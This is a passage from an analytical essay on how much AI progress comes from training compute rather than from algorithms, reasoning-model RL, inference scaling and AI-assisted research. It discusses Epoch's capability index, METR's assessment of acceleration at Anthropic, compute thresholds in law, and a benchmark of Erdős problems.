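These figures cover only the final training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute of all kinds rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once the experiments are included. A defender of compute as a measure can reasonably point to this, but it means using a company's budget in place of a model's training FLOP, and nobody can say how much of that budget belongs to which model. Compute is also hard to assign when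 a large model generates training text for a small one. Epoch asks whether the small model's total should include the compute that went into the large one, and there is no agreed answer.

GPT-5 fit a wider pattern in which the training runs that used the most compute often did not produce the best models, even as the compute of the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating its rivals. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's compute.

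o3 scored 21 points higher than GPT-4. At the rates in the Llama table, a gain that large would have required between about 25 and 400 times GPT-4's compute. Even allowing for a large error in the estimates, most of the difference must have come from something that a count of training FLOP leaves out.

### Small models that beat larger ones

Sara Hooker, who used to lead Cohere's research laboratory, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Her evidence includes leaderboard results in which small models, such as Llama-3 8B and Aya 23 8B, outperform Falcon 180B and BLOOM 176B, which have about 20 times as many parameters. She considers this a systematic trend and attributes it to techniques that add little training compute, such as fine-tuning on instructions and distillation, in which a small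 model learns from a larger one's output.

Her claim about Falcon holds on the ECI, where it scored 112 and Llama-3 8B scored 116. But her examples are stronger evidence against parameter count as a measure of ability than against compute. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama-3 8B took about 7 × 10²³, so Falcon took about five times as much compute, a much smaller gap than the one in size. BLOOM's developers used only about 370 billion tokens, or 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is less compute than the better-performing Llama-3 8B took.

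Critics usually reply to Hooker that she compares models from different years, and that developers in 2024 had better data and methods than those in 2022. Nobody claims that compute is all that matters, but within one family and one year, the larger model usually scores higher, as the Llama and Qwen results confirm.

The reply is correct but does not cover every case. In September 2023, the month of Falcon 180B's release, the French company Mistral released a 7-billion-parameter model that also scored 112. The largest Llama 2, released two months earlier, scored 114 with less than a quarter of Falcon's compute. These models had different recipes but nearly the same release date. The scores are too uncertain to show that Llama 2 was better than Falcon, but even equal ability is a poor result for a model trained with several times the compute.

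The reply has a more basic problem. Judging how close AGI is requires comparing models from different years and companies. If compute is a reliable guide to ability only within a single model family, it can help a customer choose between two sizes of Llama, but it cannot show how far the field has come.

Models released in different years can perform alike despite very different amounts of training compute. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released in April 2026, uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. It scored 145, and Claude Opus 4, released eleven months earlier, scored 143, a difference within the margin of error. If Alibaba pretrained Qwen on 40 trillion tokens, that took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, a two-hundredth of Epoch's speculative figure for Opus 4. Both compute figures are rough, but the ratio between them would have to be wrong by a factor of 200 for equal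 compute to explain the similar scores.

### Separate trends for reasoning models

Reasoning models have improved faster than the models before them. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether AI progress has sped up. It fits eight kinds of curve to past results, from a single straight line to curves that rise toward infinity, and checks how well each predicts later results. On the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the evidence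 for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape.

Epoch found no acceleration on a fourth measure, based on WeirdML. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. There were also few early results to compare with. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

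The break is evidence against using training compute to measure progress. The best models improved faster while, according to Epoch, their training compute grew more slowly than people had expected. A forecaster who fitted a line to compute and ability in early 2024 would have predicted a slowdown.

Training a model to reason at length before it answers can raise its score. In July 2025, Alibaba released reasoning and non-reasoning versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, which scored 145 and 139. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 140 in January 2025, a month after V3, the model it was built on, scored 133. At the Llama rates, gaps of this size would require two to seven times the training compute, but the developers added far less compute than the original training used. The gain is not always so large. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored only one point higher than the ordinary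 version from a month earlier.

Epoch cautions that the two groups are not cleanly separate. Developers began using more reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and more inference compute within a few months of each other. A count of training FLOP does not include inference compute.

### The missing figures

Epoch AI predicted in 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders cannot check the prediction because no public estimate of training compute seems to exist for any of the closed frontier models of 2026. Replying to readers' questions about gaps in the data at the launch of the ECI, Epoch acknowledged that compute figures were much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. Training compute is therefore hardest to use as a proxy for the models that matter most in judging the distance to AGI.

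Longer official documents also lack the detail needed to calculate a FLOP total. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, summarizes the model card for Google's newest frontier model, which describes the usual variety of data sources, typical training methods and Google's own chips.

Developers know how much compute they used to train their models, but they still build general measures of ability. They would have little need for these if training compute were enough to show how capable a model is. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a General Capability Index. Anthropic has an internal version of the ECI that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, and uses it to check whether progress has sped up. The company fits two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen model and one after, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.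 A ratio above 1 suggests an acceleration.

However, company indexes are hard for outsiders to use. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks are internal, and few results link them to Epoch's, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have relied on training compute despite these problems. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, unless the developer can show that the presumption is wrong. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its strictest requirements apply to developers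 with annual revenue above $500 million.

Hooker criticized such rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that a fixed threshold cannot track risk when the relation between compute and ability keeps changing, and that developers can improve a model in many ways that barely affect its training compute. If governments do use thresholds, she recommended adjusting them over time and combining compute with other indicators of risk.

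DeepSeek's models illustrate her point. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold. GPT-4, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is over the threshold. Yet V3 outscored GPT-4 by 7 points on the ECI, and R1 outscored it by 14. On compute alone, the European presumption would apply only to GPT-4, the weakest of the three models.

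In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended the thresholds as a first filter. Regulators would use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, then use later tests to judge how dangerous those models are. Compute suits this purpose because a developer knows it before training begins, whereas a benchmark can only be run on a trained model. For example, a company planning to train a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens can work out that it will use about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and notify the regulator in advance. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

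That defense is persuasive as long as the most capable new models are also among the largest, even if compute ranks the models within that group poorly. It does not help with a small model that matches last year's best, because a fixed threshold will miss that model even if the developer counts its compute accurately. The European law partly allows for this, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, including its benchmark results, but only once there is a model to test.

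## How much of the progress came from compute

DeepSeek's V3 outscored GPT-4 with about a sixth of the training compute, so compute is not the only cause of progress. It could still be the main cause, because the compute used to train the largest models has grown four- or fivefold a year, and better data and algorithms may have contributed less than that growth. Analysts test this by estimating how much of past improvement came from more compute and how much came from algorithmic efficiency.

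### Dividing the credit

Suppose that each year a developer uses five times as much training compute and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third. Effective compute then grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year.

Subtraction is a poor way to divide this growth between compute and algorithms, because the result depends on which is counted first. Starting from 1 unit, extra compute raises the total to 5, and better algorithms then raise it to 15. Compute has added 4 of the 14 new units, or 29%. If the algorithms are counted first, they raise the total to 3, and compute then raises it to 15. Compute has now added 12 of the 14 units, or 86%, although the developer did the same things.

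Logarithms remove the problem because they turn multiplication into addition. The natural logarithms of 5 and 3 are 1.61 and 1.10, which add up to 2.71, the natural logarithm of 15. Compute's share is 1.61 / 2.71, or 59%, whichever factor comes first. Logarithms also suit the way ability seems to grow, since across Meta's Llama models each tenfold increase in compute came with about 11 more ECI points.

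The answer depends heavily on the efficiency figure:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Compute's share, if training compute grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 70% |
| 3-fold | 59% |
| 6-fold | 47% |
| 10-fold | 41% |
| 30-fold | 32% |
| 60-fold | 28% |

Compute contributes more than efficiency only if efficiency improves less than fivefold a year. The growth of compute is fairly well known, at least up to 2025, so most of the dispute is about how fast efficiency improves.

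### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and tokens count for more in later years. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. If compute grows fivefold a year, it accounts for between 49% and 73% of the combined progress, measured on a log scale. The team concluded that compute had contributed more than algorithms had.

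That estimate is now mostly of historical interest. It ends before the first reasoning models, and it measures how well models predict text, so it leaves out whatever post-training adds.

It also shares a weakness with every estimate based on released models: newer models are usually larger. If compute had grown exactly fivefold every year, a statistician could not tell whether the extra compute or the passing years had made the models better, because the two would always rise together. Only exceptions, such as a small recent model or a large old one, help separate the two effects, and they tend to be unusual in other ways.

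Two pairs of models from Epoch's index give very different estimates of how fast training efficiency improved. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored 7 points higher with a sixth of the compute. At the rate scores rise with compute among Llama models, a 7-point lead is worth about four times the compute, so efficiency improved about 6.5-fold a year. The smallest Llama 3.1, which was undersized for its training compute, came out a year after the largest Llama 2 and scored about the same with similar compute, which implies no improvement.

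In late 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which set out the method behind the ECI, estimated efficiency from scores on many benchmarks instead of loss. Its estimates were higher than the earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that existing figures depend on limited observational data and dubious statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these could change some estimates nearly tenfold. If the true efficiency gain were thirtyfold a year instead of threefold, compute's share would fall from 59% to 32%.

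Estimates of algorithmic progress are far higher when they measure how quickly developers catch up with a known result. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an earlier result might fall 60-fold each year. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 roughly matched Claude Opus 4 eleven months later with perhaps a two-hundredth of the compute, which would imply an even faster rate.

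Catching up is easier than leading, however, because a developer who is catching up knows that the result is possible and can train a small model on a stronger one's output. The catch-up rate is the right figure for estimating how soon a cheap model will match today's best, but using it to split progress between compute and algorithms would credit algorithms with a gain that partly came from another company's compute.

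### Gains that appear only at scale

The calculation that splits progress between compute and algorithms assumes that an algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate, based on work by Ho and colleagues, that algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

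The team trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, which accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The team then surveyed other published innovations and found that they contributed less than another tenfold, for a total under 100-fold. Next, the team trained LSTMs and transformers at several scales. Loss fell faster with compute for transformers, so their advantage grew with scale. By extrapolating this to the scale of frontier models, the team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

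Suppose the advantage of transformers over LSTMs doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and that nobody invents a new algorithm after Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017. If training runs then grow a millionfold, the advantage grows 64-fold. An analyst comparing the latest transformer with an old LSTM would record 64-fold algorithmic progress since 2017, even though there were no new algorithms in that period.

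It is unclear whether to credit a gain like that to compute or to the transformer. The extra compute would have achieved much less without the transformer, which would itself have been only a modest improvement without the extra compute. In logarithms, a hundredfold gain is 46% of a 22,000-fold one, so a little over half of the efficiency gain in these figures either depends on scale or remains unexplained. If that proportion of the threefold yearly gain in the worked example were credited to compute, compute's share would rise from 59% to about 81%. If it were credited to the transformer instead, compute's share would stay at 59%.

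I find neither figure more correct than the other.

Compute's share of the progress is 81% when measured by how much would have been lost without bigger training runs, and 59% by how much the extra compute would have achieved on its own.

Epoch AI suggests that most of the measured gain from "algorithmic progress" may come from better data, in which case the name could be wrong, and that much of it may come from scaling up a handful of innovations. On that view, efficiency would not keep improving at the same rate if training runs stopped growing.

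### The Claude Mythos Preview jump

These estimates describe the whole field over years. A single company's results can show more directly what caused a change, but even then the cause is often disputed. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reads Anthropic's chart as showing about six months of progress on the company's internal version of the ECI. But outside estimates of the model's score on the public ECI put it roughly on trend. Todd's best guess is that the results differ because Anthropic's index contains more coding and other agentic tasks, in which a model carries out many steps by itself.

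The size of the jump also depends on where Anthropic puts the break between its two fitted lines. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one with the break at Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times with the break at Opus 4.6. The steeper line is fitted to very few models.

Todd considers four explanations for the jump. It could be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Anthropic could have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. The model could have learned general skills for long tasks, in which case scores on such tasks might keep accelerating. Or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Todd finds the first two most plausible. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times as large. If so, the jump brought forward some later progress, and Anthropic could not repeat it at the same pace.

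Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, guessed from Anthropic's total supply of chips that training Mythos took about 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be close to the long-run trend for the largest training runs, though it could still be an unusually big step for Anthropic. Anthropic said human researchers had made the advances without much help from AI. It gave some details to outside reviewers but did not publish them.

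The case for AI assistance relied on an informal poll in which Anthropic's technical staff put their productivity at about four times what it would be without AI. Greenblatt considers a true fourfold increase very unlikely. He explains in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that, on a straightforward reading, it would mean Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI and employees who did four hours of work in every hour, meetings included. According to Todd, Greenblatt's own estimate is about 1.6 times, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. That is too little to explain six months of progress in two months.

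### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Seven months later, METR published much better evidence, although outsiders can see little of it. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its researchers examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. METR released their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

According to the list reproduced in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw Anthropic's scores for unreleased models, training compute by area, past gains in efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. It also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

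In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* lists among the redacted parts the breakdown of progress between compute, data and algorithms, which an outsider would need to judge whether scale is the main driver.

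Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who worked on the 2020 scaling-law experiments, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

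METR found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier reported a figure of 1.7 for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from other laboratories lowers the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This judgment applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure about broader and vaguer ones. METR also warns that Anthropic's earlier rate may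 have been unusually low, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Most of the help came from AI working as an assistant rather than alone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees using the best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence.

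Compute can contribute a great deal to progress without contributing to its acceleration, which is a change in the rate of progress. If progress became 1.9 times as fast and AI assistance explains 80% of the increase in speed, AI assistance explains 38% of the current rate. With the lower estimate of 1.4 times, it explains only 23%.

Compute's share falls in the same way. If training compute supplied 59% of the old rate of progress, as in the worked example, and has kept growing at the same pace, it now supplies 59 / 1.9, or about 31%, of the new rate. On these figures, compute would no longer be the main source of progress at Anthropic, even though Anthropic would be using more of it than ever.

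The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance caused the break. Writing in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* in November 2026, he points out that the slope of the frontier ECI trend roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. The slope for Anthropic's models roughly doubled only in late 2025. He suggests that this may be the same one-time gain from large-scale RL on reasoning, a year later.

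His explanation fits the public scores and METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It would also explain why the estimate falls when METR includes other laboratories, since some of them had made the change earlier. But METR's 80% refers to the acceleration as of October 2026, and its researchers saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist could not. Later results should help decide between the two explanations, because a one-time gain would leave Anthropic on a new straight line, while growing help from AI should bend the line upward.

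### Compute for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic also uses research compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this accounts for much of what METR attributes to AI. Researchers with ten times as many ideas gain little if they cannot test them, so a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to give them more compute. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

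software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labor here includes work done by AI. If AI multiplies labor by K and research compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of K^0.55, so doubling the pace requires a K of about 3.5. Thomas Kwa guessed the same figure in a July 2026 METR note on researcher productivity. If research compute also grows by a factor of K, the exponents add up to 1, and doubling the pace requires a K of 2.

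In logarithms, AI then accounts for 55% of the combined effect and research compute for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI, which is less than half, and 36% to research compute.

His argument shows that Anthropic had reason to increase research compute, but not that it did. Chips take time to obtain, and giving more of them to researchers means taking them from customers or from training runs. Research compute had also presumably been growing for years, and only faster growth than before can explain an acceleration. If Anthropic could not increase research compute that quickly, METR's higher figure for AI could be right.

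The exponents are also uncertain. When Anthropic announced Mythos, it estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain in its staff poll, or roughly fortyfold. In Greenblatt's formula, that corresponds to a labor exponent of about 0.19 instead of 0.55. A twelvefold gain in labor would speed up progress 3.9 times with the higher exponent and 1.6 times with the lower one. Tadepalli says his main result does not depend on the specific equation, and a lower labor exponent would reduce AI's share further.

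Combining these estimates with the worked example gives a rough division of Anthropic's current rate of progress:

| Source of progress | With METR's 80% for AI | With Tadepalli's split |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, growing as before | 31% | 31% |
| Extra research compute | not separated | 17% |
| AI assistance | 38% | 21% |
| Everything else | 31% | 31% |

The table relies on doubtful assumptions, including that field-wide growth rates apply to Anthropic. But it shows that the share of progress attributed to scale depends heavily on what counts as scale. Training compute alone accounts for under a third of the progress, and including extra research compute raises the share to nearly half.

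Better data alone would not settle how much of the progress to credit to compute, because the answer also depends on what counts as the cause. If a restaurant hires a faster cook, buys a second oven to keep up with her, and then serves twice as many meals, the oven was necessary, but the restaurant bought it because of the cook. Similarly, someone can credit AI with the research compute that it made worth buying. Tadepalli counts the compute separately because a regulator could restrict it, and he thinks his result favors rules that do so.

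The choice has practical consequences for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Progress must reach twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to more compute or other inputs. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her conclusion is harder to defend if research compute explains as much of the progress as Tadepalli believes.

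### The rising cost of each step

According to the economics blog Noahpinion, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress requires more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of AI improving itself, and conclude that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Toby Ord's complaint about scaling laws was that additional training compute yields less and less improvement. Garicano and Imas suggest that research has diminishing returns too. If ideas are getting harder to find, a steady threefold yearly gain in efficiency requires more researchers and more experiments each year. The gain attributed to algorithms in the split calculation would then also depend on a growing budget, part of which pays for compute.

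Their result does not by itself show that compute is the main driver, because research spending also covers salaries and data. It is also compatible with METR's result. Progress can speed up while becoming more expensive if spending rises quickly enough, or if AI makes each researcher productive enough to outweigh the difficulty of finding new ideas.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model that assumes spending on compute also produces better algorithms. METR's time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and the paper derives from this that the two growth rates must be proportional. Compute would then account for nearly all progress, including the part that other analysts credit to algorithms, and a slowdown in compute would slow algorithmic progress too.

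The model assumes that software progress cannot keep accelerating on its own, so it cannot be evidence for that assumption. METR's finding could test it. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled while training compute kept growing at the same rate, progress could still be strictly tied to compute only if growth in research compute had sped up enough to account for the doubling.

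## Scaling reinforcement learning, inference and agents

Developers now use compute for more than training runs and experiments. Since late 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, they have also scaled up reinforcement learning, let models reason for longer, and run many copies of a model at once. People call all of this scaling, but each method uses compute to improve performance in a different way and with different returns.

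### How the compute is used

In a typical round of RL, the model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote 16 per question, according to lecture slides from Stanford (2026). A program marks each solution 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average mark is 0.25, so each right solution gets a weight of +0.75 in the adjustment and each wrong one gets −0.25, before any rescaling. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the compute spent on them.

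RL therefore works mainly on problems that the model can already solve some of the time. It is also slow, because pretraining provides a right answer for every token, while RL may provide only one score at the end of a 10,000-token solution. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

Reasoning at length helps because a model does a limited amount of calculation for each token, but it can write down intermediate results and use them in later calculations. RL teaches models to reason this way, and R1-Zero's answers got longer as they got more accurate during training.

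A developer can also run a model many times and take the most common answer. This raised the score of Google's Minerva on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains stopped before 100 samples. Voting cannot help when the model's most common answer is wrong. A reliable checker, such as the proof language Lean, removes that limit as long as the model has some chance of answering correctly. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one right answer, which the checker will find.

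Agents here are copies of a model that use tools to work through a task. They can divide the work and check one another, and each has its own context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. In 2025, many multi-agent systems relied on elaborate prompts, and Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that this would not last. OpenAI now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages, as its researcher Noam Brown explained in interviews covered by Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*.

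### Curves that level off

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1, reported that the model kept improving with more RL and with more time to think. Two graphs showed its accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, rising in a nearly straight line as compute increased on a logarithmic scale, but OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes. *T1* (2025) soon published similar curves for an open model, with limits on answer length ranging from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Raising the limit may have helped partly because fewer solutions were cut off.

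The lines cannot stay straight, because no score can exceed 100%. Khatri and colleagues (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to RL runs, each with a ceiling that the score approaches as compute grows. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a summary of their paper by the blogger Ericsson (2025), calls their work the first structured attempt at a method for scaling RL. Earlier frameworks had differed in so many small ways that researchers could hardly tell which differences mattered, and published findings often conflicted.

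Suppose a model starts at 20% and its fitted ceiling is 60%. On a simple curve of this kind, if some amount of compute takes it to 40%, ten times as much takes it to about 56%, and a hundred times as much to just under 60%. With that ceiling, more RL of the same kind will never solve the remaining problems. But Khatri and colleagues also found that different recipes have different ceilings, so a curve that levels off shows the limit of one recipe, much as the old LSTM curves did.

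### Ord's exchange rate

Ord compared the returns to RL and inference compute using the slopes of the two o1 graphs. A roughly hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a similar increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line was about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take four tenfold increases instead of two, or 10,000 times the compute.

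He found the same slope in a later OpenAI chart, where accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL training increased 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. In another chart, o3 matched o1 with about a third as many tokens, which fits his estimate if o3 had ten times as much RL training.

To compare RL with pretraining, he used two earlier estimates. They suggest that a hundredfold increase in training compute, roughly the step between the early GPT models, has about the same effect as a thousandfold increase in inference compute.

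| Gain in performance | Increase in inference compute | Increase in RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| From o1 to o3 | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| From 20% to 80% on AIME | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| One early GPT step | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |

The last row is the least certain, because it combines estimates from different systems and tasks, including board games.

Scaling RL added little to total training compute at first because developers had used so little RL. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten adds only 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, as a chart from xAI suggested they were for Grok 4, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, and Ord calculates that a millionfold increase would mean replacing each chip with five data centers the size of the original. In November 2025 he expected RL to bring perhaps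 one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which developers would have to rely on inference.

Inference costs more in the long run because users pay for it every time. Ord attributes most of the gain in the first reasoning models to chains of thought about 30 times longer, which make each answer about 30 times as expensive. In an interview, *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, he describes a preview of o3 that wrote as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a task his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes. He sees this as giving the model more time rather than more intelligence. Someone who defines AGI by the work it can do may not care about that distinction, but they would still care how much the work costs.

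Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by making longer reasoning useful, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure because Ord had only a few data points, mostly from one company's charts, and because better algorithms can change the slope. Epoch cites a study in which one RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common method, although at a much smaller scale than o1. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's figure from 10,000 to 100, which would make scaling RL as efficient as scaling inference.

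Epoch also notes that RL lets models do some tasks that no amount of inference would have made possible before, so there is no exchange rate between RL and inference for those tasks. Ord's figure applies to tests on which models already do reasonably well and could do better with more thought.

Inference is also getting cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used 5 million to reach the same score, but its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch estimates that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, but warns that this may partly reflect small models that do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

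Ord was right that RL would come to need a lot of compute, since the later stages of training now rival pretraining in compute use. Yet the top ECI score was still rising by 14 points a year in September 2026. His estimate reasonably describes OpenAI's early recipes, but it is weak evidence of how well later ones scale.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Most inference curves come from tests with known answers, but in September 2026 Epoch AI released a test whose answers were unknown. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests five models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsettled in August. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main catalog of Erdős problems, picked them from 652 open ones as especially interesting and difficult. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time.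 It has no internet access, but it can delegate work to subagents and search 476,000 older papers.

AI companies rarely report their own mathematical results in a way that allows this kind of accounting. In August, OpenAI claimed that a version of GPT-6 Astra had solved ten long-standing problems for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026* that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them.

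On Epoch's test, a pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch's software calculated its costs at Sol's rates, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. At Astra's actual prices, its failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each. Astra also disproved a third conjecture, at an actual cost of $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score because the attempt went over budget.

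They then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or a different setup. Across all attempts it solved five problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

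All this cost over $220,000 in compute. The extra attempts took most of the money but added only two problems, because Astra had already disproved problem 1 in the main run. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems and failed every time. If each of those attempts had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 2%. More likely, Astra can solve a few of the problems but not most of them.

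The researchers take a more favorable view and conclude that "spending more finds more". Two of the five problems were solved only once in three attempts, and four of the successes cost more than $300. But these results are not a proper scaling curve, because the researchers varied the setup as well as the budget and attempted some problems more often than others. They recommend a systematic study.

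The Lean requirement probably makes Astra look worse at mathematics than it is. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an 18-page proof of another Erdős problem that took 1.2 million lines to formalize, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. In a failed attempt, Astra may therefore have used some of its compute to translate mathematics into Lean rather than to solve the problem.

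A fixed dollar budget also buys more each year. If the cost of a given capability falls fivefold a year, the $617 proof of problem 571 will cost less than $300 in about six months. Scores could then rise without any new mathematical ability, as they can when developers spend more on each question.

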